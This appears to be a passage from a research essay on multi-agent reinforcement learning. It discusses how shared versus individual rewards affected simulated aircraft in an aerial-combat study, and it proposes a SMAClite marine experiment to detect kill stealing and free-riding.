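One comparison outside StarCraft gives separate results for different kinds of agent. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of simulated aircraft to fight two opponents. One type was fast and agile and carried rockets. The other was slower and had no rockets, but its cannon had a longer range.

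Under the individual reward, an aircraft earned 1 to 2 points for destroying an opponent. It lost 2 points if an opponent destroyed it, 2 for destroying a teammate and 5 for leaving the area. In the shared version, each aircraft received its own reward plus half of its teammate's. A third version kept individual rewards but also penalised the victim of friendly fire. Selmonaj and colleagues tested the trained aircraft in 1,000 battles, and those trained with the shared reward performed worst.

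Both aircraft types averaged about 1 point under the individual reward. Under the shared reward, the agile type's average rose and the other type's fell. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret this as a credit assignment problem and a possible sign of lazy agents.

The aircraft's own results may have differed more than their average rewards do. If the averages include the shared part, sharing halves the gap between two teammates' own rewards. For example, averages of 1.2 and 0.9 would mean the aircraft earned 1.0 and 0.4 by themselves, because 1.0 + 0.4/2 = 1.2 and 0.4 + 1.0/2 = 0.9. In that case, sharing would have left the agile aircraft's own results unchanged and made the other's much worse.

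This still doesn't show that the slower aircraft was free-riding. It received half of its teammate's reward whatever it did, which could have made it harder to learn from its own mistakes. Kill counts might have helped, but Selmonaj and colleagues report kills by aircraft type only for the individual reward and the version with the extra friendly-fire penalty. The extra penalty reduced kills and losses slightly and led to more draws, which suggests more cautious flying.

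The result may not carry over to StarCraft. A single hit destroyed an aircraft, so individual rewards did not carry the risk they would in SMAC, where a teammate can steal the kill of a worn-down enemy. Each team had only two aircraft, of different types, and they could shoot each other down. Unlike SMAC's shared reward, the one used here was only partly shared.

### A test that would separate the effects

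SMAClite would be a good place to look for kill stealing and free-riding directly. Researchers could train teams of five marines against six with MAPPO and change only how they divide the reward. Each agent would maximise its own return under one of three rules:

| Part of the reward | Shared | Split by damage | Paid for last hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per hit point removed | Equally | To the marine that dealt the damage | To the marine that dealt the damage |
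| 10 points per kill | Equally | In proportion to damage dealt to that enemy | To the marine that fired the last shot |
| 200 points for victory | Equally | Equally | Equally |

The team's total reward is the same under every rule. The last two rules differ only in who gets the kill bonus, so any difference in how agents behave under them should come from competition for last shots. Comparing the shared reward with the damage split would show whether individual rewards reduce idleness.

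Kill stealing would be clearest when an enemy has exactly 9 hit points left. As in the shoot-or-wait example, a marine then gains from letting a teammate shoot first only under the last-hit rule. If agents learn to exploit this, marines under that rule should withhold more shots at 9 hit points when a teammate is also ready to fire, but not at 39, where waiting one round can't bring a kill within reach.

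SMAClite can copy a battle in progress, so researchers could test this further by copying a battle at a moment when a marine waited and moving its teammate out of range. If the marine was waiting for its teammate's shot, it should now be more likely to fire. The result could be hard to interpret, because a marine left alone may also have good reason to retreat.

Researchers could measure free-riding mainly by each marine's damage per round alive and the proportion of useful shots it withheld, whatever the enemy's health. They could then replace the least active marine with an idle one for whole battles. If the team won just as often and the other four had been fighting, according to the log, the replaced marine was probably free-riding. Researchers should also be able to tell from the log whether it had been drawing fire or blocking enemies.

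Some training choices matter as much as the reward rule. In at least some runs, each marine should have its own network, so that one can specialise in idling, and starting positions should be random, to rule out memorised moves. Researchers should also compare teams at points in training when they win equally often, so that they don't mistake poor skill for free-riding.

The test would need more runs than the three per condition in the Softmax experiment. If the proportion of withheld shots varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 16 runs per rule, or 48 in total, would be enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Michalski and colleagues ran most of their SMAClite training for 4 million steps, with one processor core and a 48-hour limit per run, so 48 cores could probably finish the experiment in about two days.
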